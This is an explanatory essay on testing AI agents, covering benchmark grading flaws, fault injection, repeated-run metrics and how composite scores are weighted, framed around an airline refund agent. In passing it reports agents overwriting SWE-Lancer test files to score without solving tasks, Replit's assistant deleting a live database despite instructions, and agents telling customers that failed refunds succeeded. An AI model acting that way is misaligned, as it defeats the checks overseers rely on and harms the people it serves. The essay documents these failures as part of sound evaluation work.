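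The success scores also depend on a fallible judge. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for the rubric was 0.53. In one dialogue, a time-zone tool ignored daylight saving time and Opus 4.8 corrected the error, but the judge failed the model because it had to check answers against the tools. ToolTurns is therefore better evidence that a model can score well on the rubric and still fail than it is of any model's exact success rate.

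### When the test is wrong

A whole-task score is only as good as the task author's definition of success, which can be incomplete. The technology news site The Decoder describes a τ²-bench task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed", in which a customer with a Basic Economy ticket wanted to change flights. The policy did not allow changes for that fare, so the expected answer was a refusal. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed cabin upgrades on every reservation and worked out that the customer could upgrade first, then change flights under the new fare's rules.

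An airline whose tickets are cheap because customers cannot change them might want to close this loophole. Even so, the failing grade misrepresents the agent's ability. Grading the outcome lets an agent use an unexpected method, but only to reach a result that the test author has already accepted.

Many tests have simpler faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets two main conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in how they reported results.

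τ-bench was one of the seven benchmarks with invalid tasks. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks, so it scored 38%, higher than an agent using GPT-4o, although it could not read a booking or apply a rule. BFCL's irrelevance tests have the same weakness. A stricter airline test would also require the agent to tell the customer why it had refused.

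Graders can score agents too high or too low. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, agents could score 100% without solving any tasks by overwriting the test files. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes or arrangement in memory, and so overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, underestimated one agent's performance on its browser tasks by 28 points because websites had changed and 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked.

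Later audits found more errors in the airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. Its replacement, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26. Some of the rejected tasks had the wrong passenger details in the answer key, and others required the agent to cancel flights against policy. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since added community corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

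Repairing a benchmark's tasks can change scores considerably. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed 28 of the previous version's 89 tasks. Most of the agents in its comparison scored higher afterward, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%. Scores from before and after a repair are therefore not directly comparable, even when the benchmark's name has barely changed.

### Reference solutions and transcripts

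A reference solution is a known answer that passes every grader. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct result. The checklist recommends a program that produces such solutions, and Xu and colleagues required proof that full marks were possible on each of their tasks.

τ²-bench makes this check part of how it builds its telecom tasks. Each small problem has one function that creates it, another that fixes it and a third that tests the result. To create a task, software combines several problems, applies all the fixes and confirms that the tests pass. It also confirms that the task remains unsolved until every fix is in place, which rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing only part of the work.

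A reference solution cannot show whether a grader also accepts bad answers. Testers can check for this by running a deliberately useless agent, as Zhu and colleagues did with the one that returned empty replies. Suspiciously consistent results can also point to a flaw. When the researchers revised CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they noticed that agents always passed one kind of attack. The task was to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact it themselves. Closing that shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. At the other extreme, Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is usually broken.

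Even these checks would probably have missed Opus 4.5's upgrade, because the expected refusal was a valid reference solution. Someone has to read the transcript to discover a valid answer that nobody anticipated. Reading transcripts can also reveal instructions that conflict with the grading. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found tasks in which agents were instructed to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

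Software can narrow down which transcripts need a second look. Liu and colleagues used fixed rules to flag suspicious scores. A second judge, from a different model family, then examined the transcript and the files and decided whether the score should stand. The rules checked only for undeserved credit, though, so they would not have flagged a valid solution that the first judge had marked as a failure.

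## The case for testing faults and repeated runs

If an airline's agent refunds $240 correctly in one test with no faults, it has shown that it can do the job, but the airline also needs to know how often it will succeed. Customers will make the same request thousands of times in different words, and the payment system will sometimes be slow or unavailable. Some evaluators therefore care most about how an agent handles faults and whether it succeeds every time.

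Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take this view from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. Certification in those fields requires a system to behave consistently and degrade predictably under stress, not just perform well on average. They cite agents that seemed capable in internal assessments and then did damage, such as Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

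They also argue that the standard should be higher when nobody checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reviews the code. But if the airline's agent sends refunds without review, every failure reaches a customer.

### Five faults and the right response to each

The right response depends on the fault. Here are five that could affect the refund:

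| Fault | What the agent should do | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool times out | Check whether the payment went through, and retry if it didn't | One refund of $240 |
| The payment tool rejects "240 dollars" | Correct the amount and resend the request | One refund of $240 |
| The customer has two bookings and doesn't say which one she means | Ask her | One refund, for the booking she names |
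| The tool that finds bookings by number is missing | Search by the customer's name | One refund of $240 |
| The fare rules do not allow a refund | Refuse and explain why | No refund, and an accurate message |

An agent that always retries will keep sending "240 dollars", and one that always turns to a person will hand over cases it could have solved. The test therefore partly measures whether the agent reads the error correctly.

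*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early set of such tests, built by Apple researchers. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a text message while the simulated phone's mobile service is off. The messaging tool keeps returning a connection error until the agent turns the service on. In a harder version, low-battery mode prevents the agent from doing that, so it has to turn off low-battery mode and then turn on mobile service before it can send the message.

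BFCL has multi-turn tests in which a function or parameter is missing. In a sample run shown by EvalScope, Alibaba's qwen-plus passed 5 of 10 ordinary multi-turn conversations, 2 of 10 with a missing parameter and 1 of 10 with a missing function. With only ten conversations per group, chance could explain these gaps, so a real evaluation would need the full set.

Lu and colleagues made some scenarios impossible by removing a necessary tool. They also defined "minefields", forbidden actions that reduce the score to zero, much as a blocking rule does. In one example, the agent had to calculate the time between two dates but had no way to find out the current time. GPT-4 made up a time and gave it to the calculation tool, so it scored zero. These scenarios are harder than BFCL's irrelevance tests, where the available tools often have nothing to do with the request, because the agent has almost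 all the tools it needs and must notice that one is missing.

An agent that never acts would do well on impossible scenarios, as it would on the irrelevance tests, so a tester should pair each impossible scenario with a solvable version that includes the missing tool.

### Injecting a fault, step by step

A tester can't wait for the payment system to time out, so the usual method is fault injection, which means causing the fault on purpose. For the refund, it could work like this:

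1. Choose a scenario that the agent often completes, and fix the booking, the policy, the customer's instructions and the starting database.
2. Run it several times without a fault to find the normal success rate.
3. Choose a fault and the step where it will occur. For example, the first call to the payment tool times out and the second one works.
4. Decide what now counts as success.
5. Restore the database before each new trial, and run the scenario as many times as before with the fault in place.
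6. Grade the outcomes, compare them with the clean runs, and calculate the recovery rate.

The fourth step matters because a fault can change the right answer. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) start with scenarios in which every tool works. They then replace a tool's response with an error, incomplete data or several plausible matches, and regenerate the expected tool calls and grading criteria after each change. For instance, if the airline's payment tool stays down for the whole trial, the correct outcome might be that the agent issues no refund, honestly tells the customer so and transfers them to a person.

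The recovery rate counts only the trials with the fault. It is 40% for agent A and 60% for agent B. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide the success rate with faults by the success rate without them and cap the result at 1. A scores 40 ÷ 70 = 0.57, and B scores 60 ÷ 65 = 0.92. This ratio shows how much the faults reduce each agent's success rate, but a weak agent can still score high. An agent that completes 10% of tasks with or without faults scores 1.

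Many testers inject faults at random instead of at a set step. If each tool call has a 20% chance of failing, a refund that takes four calls has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of running without a fault. Counting those trials would inflate the recovery rate, so the tester should leave them out. Random faults also make comparisons less fair, because an agent that makes more calls will encounter more faults.

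### How much damage faults do

Findings differ on how badly faults hurt agents, largely because researchers inject very different faults. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models were barely affected by an injector that triggers a fault on 20% of calls. Of these faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits (refusals because of too many requests) and 15% network errors, and the rest are incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

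However, few of those faults reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The share of calls that still fail is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. A task with four calls would therefore have only about an 8% chance of showing the agent any fault. The high scores suggest that an agent behind good retry software will rarely notice brief faults, but they are weak evidence that the models themselves can recover.

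*ReliabilityBench* passes more faults on to the agent. It compares ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion agents, which also reflect on their failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). These rates are per fault, not per trial, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The same benchmark tested some faults separately, with 80 runs each. Agents passed 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete responses and 75 with rate limits. When they hit a rate limit, they sometimes gave up instead of waiting and trying again. That is useful to engineers, but a difference of four runs is too small to show which fault is worst. The tasks were also easy, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

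Meta's Gaia2 benchmark tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. Its noise condition adds random tool failures, changes to the tools' definitions and distractions such as spam emails to existing scenarios (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, *Gaia2*, 2026). GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 35.4% in this condition, compared with 69.2% on tasks that required many actions and 79.6% on search tasks.

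Those scores come from different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of noise. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025), reports a better comparison, in which Claude Sonnet 4 faced several levels of noise on the same set of scenarios:

| Noise level | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| Low | 35.0% |
| Medium (the benchmark's default) | 23.8% |
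| High | 8.1% |

The small rise at the low noise level is probably chance. At the default level, where 10% of tool calls fail and ten irrelevant events arrive each minute, the agent lost about a quarter of its successes, and at the high level it lost about three quarters. Because the noise combines several disturbances, the scores cannot show whether the failed calls, the changed tools or the irrelevant events caused most of the losses. Introducing a fault at a set step would show this.

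### Honest failures and false reports of success

Two agents with the same recovery rate can treat customers differently when they fail. If the payment system stays down, an honest agent tells the customer that the refund hasn't gone through and passes the case to a colleague. A dishonest or confused agent tells her that the money is on its way, and she may wait weeks before she finds out that it isn't.

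Agent B fails in 40 of every 100 trials with a fault, so its recovery rate is 60% whether or not it reports those failures honestly. If it reports all 40, the airline's staff can finish those cases, but if it reports them as successes, 40 customers are left with a false promise and the airline has no list of who they are.

To tell these cases apart, the tester has to compare the agent's closing message with the database. Each trial with a fault then counts as a recovery, an honest failure or a false report. False reports should also include cases where the payment went through but the agent says it failed, because the customer may then claim the money again.

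Agents are not very good at detecting their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. On τ-bench's airline tasks, all the agents were severely overconfident, although newer Claude models were somewhat better. For most models, the ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. It would be safer for the airline to check each refund in the payment records than to rely on the agent's report.

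### Running the same task again

Repeated trials show how often an agent succeeds at the same task even when nothing goes wrong. If the agent has the same chance p of success on each of k independent trials, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a p = 70% chance of success on each of k = 3 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%, and the chance of three successes is 0.7³ = 34.3%. The same agent can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on which figure is reported.

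These formulas apply to one task. For a benchmark, the tester calculates pass@k and pass^k for each task and averages them, and the result depends on how the failures are spread:

| How the agent performs | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of success on every task | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| Always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

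The airline can use pass^3 to judge what kind of failures to expect. It doesn't measure the share of customers who get their refund, because either agent would fail about 300 of 1,000 customers if their requests resembled the test. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, such as refunds for group bookings, the airline can send those to its staff. If it fails at random, any type of request can fail, but a second attempt will often work, provided that something detects the failure and undoes any damage.

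Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent. A programmer who can test several proposed fixes needs only one that works, but an airline customer requesting a refund gets one attempt and isn't helped if the agent would have succeeded on others.

Running more than k trials gives a better estimate of pass^k. When k is 3, for example, three trials are too few to estimate a task's true success rate well. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five trials. There are ten ways to choose three of those trials, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

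Real agents fall between the two rows of the table. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, July 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting app. Each model tried every task three times, each time with a fresh copy of the database. A trial passed only if the final changes exactly matched the correct ones.

Kimi-K3 had the highest average success rate, 73.79%, with a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%. It succeeded in all three runs on 190 tasks, in one or two runs on 93 and in none on 40. If its chance of success had been 73.79% on every task, its pass@3 would have been about 98% and its pass^3 about 40%. Many of its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, but its results varied between runs on more than a quarter of the tasks.

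The choice of measure also affects which model looks better:

| Model | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.79% | 87.62% | 58.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.03% | 82.97% | 57.59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.78% | 84.33% | 50.81% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.10% | 80.50% | 52.32% |

Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on pass@3 but trails it by almost seven points on pass^3. It also beats Grok 4.5 on the first two measures and loses on the third by only about five tasks.

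Better tools can make an agent more consistent. When Zheng and colleagues let the models write and run code, so that one short program could replace dozens of separate calls, Opus 4.8's pass^3 rose to 68.66%, the highest of any model tested.

Repeating an identical test doesn't cover the different ways real customers word the same request. *ReliabilityBench* reworded its tasks, added irrelevant details and had the user correct themselves partway through. Its main model's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the models' results differed much more when tasks were reworded than when faults were injected. The airline should therefore repeat the refund test with several versions of the customer's message, including some with typos and missing punctuation.

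### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' reliability has improved less than their accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling questions, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Accuracy rose steadily over the period. Overall reliability, an average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

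The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas a GAIA task on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. Each result comes from a single harness, so another harness might give different results.

The conclusion also depends on what one means by reliability. The researchers deliberately separate it from accuracy, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. For a task with success rate p, their score for consistent outcomes is:

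consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. If a new model raises the success rate on every task from 10% to 90%, its consistency score stays at 0.64, even though pass^3, the chance that three runs all succeed, rises from 0.1% to 72.9%.

Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, which may be partly because a model that reliably fails gets a high score. The researchers' explanation is that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

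The study is good evidence that agents' predictability has not improved as much as their accuracy. It doesn't show that agents have made little progress at completing the same task every time, which pass^k measures better. An airline that wants dependable refunds should look at pass^k first, then use the consistency score to see whether the remaining failures follow a pattern.

### Are injected faults too artificial?

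One objection to fault injection is that the tester invents both the faults and how often they happen, so an agent may lose marks for problems it would never meet. The researchers accept part of this objection. *ReliabilityBench* acknowledges that its tasks lack the live data, logins and outside services of real systems. Rabanser and colleagues say their tests leave out common disruptions such as a reorganised database or a new version of a tool.

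Invented fault frequencies make predictions of an overall success rate unreliable, but they matter less for the recovery rate, which measures what the agent does after a fault. A timeout message looks the same to the agent whether the tester or the payment company caused it. The airline can use its own logs to find out how often timeouts occur and weight the results accordingly, and it can copy real error messages from those logs into the test. Some of the faults also occur naturally, since customers leave out information and ask for impossible things every day.

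A more serious problem is that injected faults can be too easy. Both studies inject faults at random, call by call, but a real outage can last for an hour and affect every call. An agent that succeeds by retrying immediately will do better in the test than during an outage.

The injectors also make retrying safer than it is in real use. In *ReliabilityBench*, a recoverable fault returns an error message without running the tool. When the injector used by Rabanser and colleagues gives up on a call, it doesn't run the tool either. The agent can therefore repeat the request without risking the double payment that can follow a real timeout. A test for this risk should have the airline process the payment and then discard the reply.

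## The case for one score with published weights

The airline has six scores after testing its two agents in all three layers, but it can deploy only one agent, so somebody has to decide which results matter more. Supporters of composite scores want that decision written as a formula that anyone can read.

Supporters of a single score point out that people combine the results anyway. Suppose a manager looks at the table and picks B because it "seems steadier". She has given B's 20-point lead with faults more weight than A's leads of 10 and 5 points, but her colleagues can't see how she weighted them. If she writes down that each layer counts for a third, the payments team can object that only one refund in ten runs into a fault. With a written formula, every agent is also scored using the same weights, whereas someone comparing results by eye can give more weight to whichever test favours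 the supplier she already prefers.

The problem grows with the number of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, six models each led at least one of the nine evaluations, so a company that wants to use one model has to accept a lower score on some of them.

Economists had this argument long before language-model agents existed, because they rank countries on qualities, such as competitiveness, that no single statistic captures. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two camps. Aggregators think a summary number can capture something real and gets attention that a long table would not. Non-aggregators would publish only the table, because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook sides with neither camp. It says there is no objective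 way to set weights, but a composite can still be valid if the whole process is transparent.

### From test results to one number

To build a composite score, the tester chooses the components, brings them to a common scale, gives each a weight and adds them up.

The choice of components affects how much each ability counts, even before weights are set. If two tests measure the same ability, that ability counts twice. A high correlation between two tests suggests this but doesn't prove it. In the handbook's example, an index of business technology, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two may still be different aspects of the subject, so whoever builds the index has to consider what each one measures.

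On the common scale, a higher number must always mean a better result. Artificial Analysis therefore counts one minus a model's hallucination rate, because a high rate of made-up answers is bad. With scores s and weights w that add up to 1, the composite is a weighted mean:

composite = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

If the airline gives its three layers equal weights, the results are:

A: (95 + 70 + 40) ÷ 3 = 68.3

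B: (85 + 65 + 60) ÷ 3 = 70.0

With equal weights, B wins by 1.7 points, although other weights would put A ahead. Equal weights are as much a choice as any others. Here they make a point on an isolated skill worth as much as a point on recovering from faults.

The airline's scores are all percentages, so it can add them as they are. Artificial Analysis can't do this because one of its components, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, which estimates strength from head-to-head comparisons, in this case between different models' work on the same office tasks. At the launch of version 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with a rating of 1812, and Claude Opus 5.5 led the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 with 46%. Both tests have a weight of 15%. If the company added 15% of each raw number, the Elo rating would almost entirely determine the result, because a lead of 100 Elo points would add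 15 points to the total, as much as the difference between solving none of the coding tasks and solving all of them.

Raschka (2026), who shows the index's results in an online gallery of language models, converts the rating like this:

common score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000

He sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, or 65.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. A lead of 100 Elo points is worth 5 points on that scale and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points in the total. The end points of 500 and 2500 matter as much as the weight. If they were 1000 and 2000, each Elo point between them would count double, even though the published weight would still be 15%.

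Another drawback of Elo ratings is that a model's rating can change after its tests are over, for example when new models join the comparison. According to Raschka, Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating it uses in the official total.

A common way to rescale scores is the min-max method, which the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* explains. The tester subtracts the lowest value from each score and divides by the range, so the worst result becomes 0 and the best becomes 100. This can go badly wrong with few agents. Between A and B, whichever is ahead on a layer gets 100 and the other gets 0:

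| Layer | A, original | B, original | A, min-max | B, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 95 | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole task | 70 | 65 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole task with faults | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal-weight composite | 68.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

No test result or weight has changed, but A now wins easily because its 5-point lead on whole tasks counts as much as B's 20-point lead with faults. Adding a third agent could change the scores again. The airline would do better to keep its percentages, because their end points of 0 and 100 don't depend on which agents it compares.

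### What a weight means

Most people read a weight as a statement of importance. Kovacic, in *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides on composite indicators, lists that meaning alongside another one, a trade-off between components. In a weighted sum, only the trade-off describes what the formula does. The number of points on component j that make up for the loss of one point on component i is

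wᵢ ÷ wⱼ

Suppose the airline's managers agree that handling faults is "twice as important" as single skills, and set the weights at 40% and 20%. Under these weights, two extra points on single skills make up for one lost point on faults, however badly the agent handles faults. But the managers may have meant that they would never deploy an agent that handles faults badly. The OECD handbook warns about this mismatch and recommends other methods of combining scores when weights are meant to express importance.

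Thinking of weights as rates of exchange makes them easier to set, because the airline can ask what it would actually give up. If one refund in ten runs into a fault, an agent's expected success rate is

0.9 × success without faults + 0.1 × success with faults

This is a composite with weights of 90% and 10%, which gives A 67.0% and B 64.5%. Single skills get no weight, because only finished refunds count. The calculation assumes that the faults in the test resemble the real ones and that every failure costs the same. If a failure after a timeout tends to mean a double payment, the airline has a reason to raise the second weight.

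### AgentBench and weighting by difficulty

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for language-model agents, based its weights on the test results. It tested 27 models in eight environments, including a command line, a card game and a simulated shop. Models scored much higher in some environments than in others, averaging 30.7 in web shopping but 3.5 in lateral thinking puzzles, in which the model has to reconstruct a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions.

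The easy environments would have dominated a plain average. More than 40% of the total for Codellama-34b, the best of the open models, would have come from web shopping. The researchers therefore divided each model's score in an environment by the average score of all the models in that environment, then took the mean of the eight results. A model that was exactly average in every environment would score 1.

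The table applies the method to GPT-4, the best model at the time. The last column shows what a perfect score in each environment would contribute.

| Environment | Average of 27 models | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's score ÷ average | Perfect score ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 | 9.26 |
| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 | 7.69 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 | 7.19 |
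| Card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 | 8.33 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 | 28.57 |
| Household tasks | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 | 7.69 |
| Web shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 | 3.26 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 | 8.62 |
| **Mean** | | | **4.01** | **10.08** |

The method kept web shopping from dominating the combined score, as its designers intended. It also made one point on the puzzles count as much as almost nine on web shopping, a ratio few people would have chosen directly. That ratio depends on which models took part. If the researchers had averaged the scores of only the eight commercial models, leaving out 19 mostly weak open ones, a puzzle point would have counted as much as about seven shopping points.

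The researchers fixed the weights so that later studies could use them too, but fixed weights become a problem as models improve. For an average model in 2023, each environment supplied an eighth of the total. For a model with perfect scores, the puzzles would supply 35% and web shopping 4%. The weights were meant to keep any one environment from dominating the total, but the puzzles would dominate it because the models of 2023 did so badly on them. Recalculating the weights from new averages would restore the balance, but it would also change every old score and make a model's score depend on which other models were tested.

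### BFCL and the shift towards longer work

In version 4 of the function-calling benchmark BFCL, the weights are fixed percentages. As EvalScope's guide sets out, the overall score is

0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

The agentic score is the average of the web search and memory scores. The live and non-live parts mostly test single-turn function calls, using user-contributed requests in the live part and curated requests in the non-live part. The hallucination part consists of the irrelevance tests. One point on the agentic part adds as much to the overall score as four points on the non-live part.

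EvalScope's small sample run of qwen-plus is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Part | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | 35.8 | 14.3 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 37.5 | 11.3 |
| Live | 10% | 85.0 | 8.5 |
| Non-live | 10% | 85.0 | 8.5 |
| Hallucination | 10% | 95.0 | 9.5 |
| **Overall** | | | **52.1** |

An unweighted average of the five parts would be 67.7. The official weights lower the score by more than 15 points because the model is good at single calls and poor at longer tasks.

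Counting every test equally would also have been a weighting, and a strange one, because single-turn tests would have carried 71% of the score. They make up that share of the benchmark largely because they take little work to write and grade. The official score gives them a weight of only 30%.

EvalScope gives the formula without explaining why agentic tasks count for 40% of the score. A likely reason is that they are harder. Patil and colleagues found that leading models excel at single-turn calls but still struggle with memory and long-horizon reasoning, and a test that most good models pass can't separate them. This would justify giving agentic tasks a higher weight, but it hardly justifies exactly 40%.

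Because the formula is public, other researchers can change it and show what they changed. The web search tests need a paid search service, and EvalScope warns that results may be all zeros if the account runs out of credit. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), which describes a system for training models automatically, leaves these tests out. Counting them as zero would cap the overall score at 80, so the researchers removed their 20% weight and divided the remaining weights by 0.8. Multi-turn tests then make up 37.5% of the score, memory tests 25% and each of the other parts 12.5%. With these weights, qwen-plus scores 51.4, close to the official 52.1. Counting web search as zero would give it 41.1.

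*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026), a paper on training models with several rewards at once, goes further and reports a plain average of the live, non-live and multi-turn parts. On that measure, qwen-plus would score 69.2. Both papers state their formulas, so a careful reader can tell that neither figure belongs on the official leaderboard, but someone who sees only "BFCL-v4" beside a number could easily mistake it for an official score.

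### The Intelligence Index and its four equal categories

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index covers much more than tool calls. Its four categories carry 25% each, and Artificial Analysis divides them among nine evaluations:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight | Uses tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete linked tasks in large office projects | 15% | Yes |
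| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in business software | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions from long documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code to a standard its maintainers would accept | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete command-line tasks | 10% | Yes |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research tasks in a terminal | 15% | Yes |
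| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts (10%) and avoid making them up (5%) | 15% | No |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% | No |

Evaluations that use tools account for 70% of the total, so a model that only answers questions well cannot get a high score. But not all of that 70% is agent work in the full sense, since the tool in the physics test just runs Python code.

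Setting the category shares first prevents a category from gaining influence just because it has more tests. If all nine evaluations had equal weights, knowledge work would make up a third of the total and each of the other categories 22%.

The weights imply some debatable trade-offs. One point on FrontierCode 2.0 counts as much as three on AutomationBench-AA. On AA-Omniscience, a model's total stays the same if its accuracy rises by one point and its hallucination rate rises by two. An airline whose agent quotes refund rules to customers might well reject that trade-off.

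The index also leaves out things a buyer would care about, such as cost. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6.1 Sol had 55, but Opus cost $10.04 per task and Sol $1.27. Artificial Analysis publishes these costs separately. It has also retired two τ-bench-family tests, on telecom support and banking, so the current index contains no dedicated customer-service benchmark. The company cautions that the index may not apply to every use.

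### What reasons do designers give?

Artificial Analysis has explained some of its weights. In version 4.2, released in September 2026, it doubled the share of private, held-out test data to 40% because developers can tune their models to public tests. It also wanted tasks closer to real work. In version 5, the private share rose to 60%.

Protection against cheating makes a test more trustworthy, but it has little to do with how much a point on that test is worth to a user. If the private tests are mostly about coding, giving them more weight also makes coding count for more in the overall score. Artificial Analysis fixes each category at 25%, which limits this side effect to the choice of tests within a category. The launch announcement gives no reason for weighting the four categories equally, or for giving FrontierCode 2.0 15% and Terminal-Bench 4.0 10%.

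Another reason to change an index is saturation, which occurs when most models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from version 4.2 for this reason. In November, it removed a saturated safety test from its Decision Index, which ranks models that make quick choices between given options. It also cut the weight of the When2Call test from 25% to 10% without giving a specific reason.

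Researchers sometimes justify equal weights too. *MemEmo* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI memory systems handle emotional information, assigns 25% to each of four tasks because its researchers consider all four equally significant for human-like memory. Even if they are, it would take a further argument to show that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another. The researchers also say that equal weights prevent a single task from dominating the ranking. Equal weights can't guarantee this, because a task on which systems' scores differ widely will still affect the ranking more than one on which they all score about the same.

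The most useful reason comes from another Artificial Analysis product. For its Capability Indexes, Artificial Analysis reweights largely the same tests for different professions, according to how often each ability appears in that field's real tasks. It draws on a classification of work activities modelled on O*NET, a US database of occupations. The weights differ considerably:

| Component | Intelligence Index v5 | Strategy and operations | Legal |
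|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| AA-Omniscience, knowledge | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Coding and science tests | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the two professional indexes, the knowledge questions also come from the relevant field. A law firm can dispute these weights by comparing them with how its own lawyers spend the week, which it can't do with an unexplained 25%. But frequency is only part of what matters, since an invented court case may be rare and still harm a lawyer far more than a dozen clumsy summaries. The weights are all multiples of 5%, so they must reflect some rounding or judgment as well as the task data.

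*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on measuring progress towards general AI, draws on psychology instead. It proposes weights for ten abilities, from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for processing speed, based partly on how strongly each is associated with general intelligence in people. Whether that pattern holds for machines is an open question, and the paper presents the numbers as illustrative. Its practical advice that laboratories publish the equal-weight score next to the one with reasoned weights, and show how the results differ, is easier to accept.

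The airline has no such theory, but it has staff who know what goes wrong. The OECD handbook describes budget allocation, a method in which each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the components. It works for up to about 10 or 12 components. With more, the experts find it too hard to keep them all in mind. The airline could give 100 points each to people from customer service, payments and engineering, and publish the individual allocations along with the average. It should do this before anyone sees how A and B performed, and tell the participants that their points express how much of one score they would give up for another.

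## The case for a scale estimated from the results

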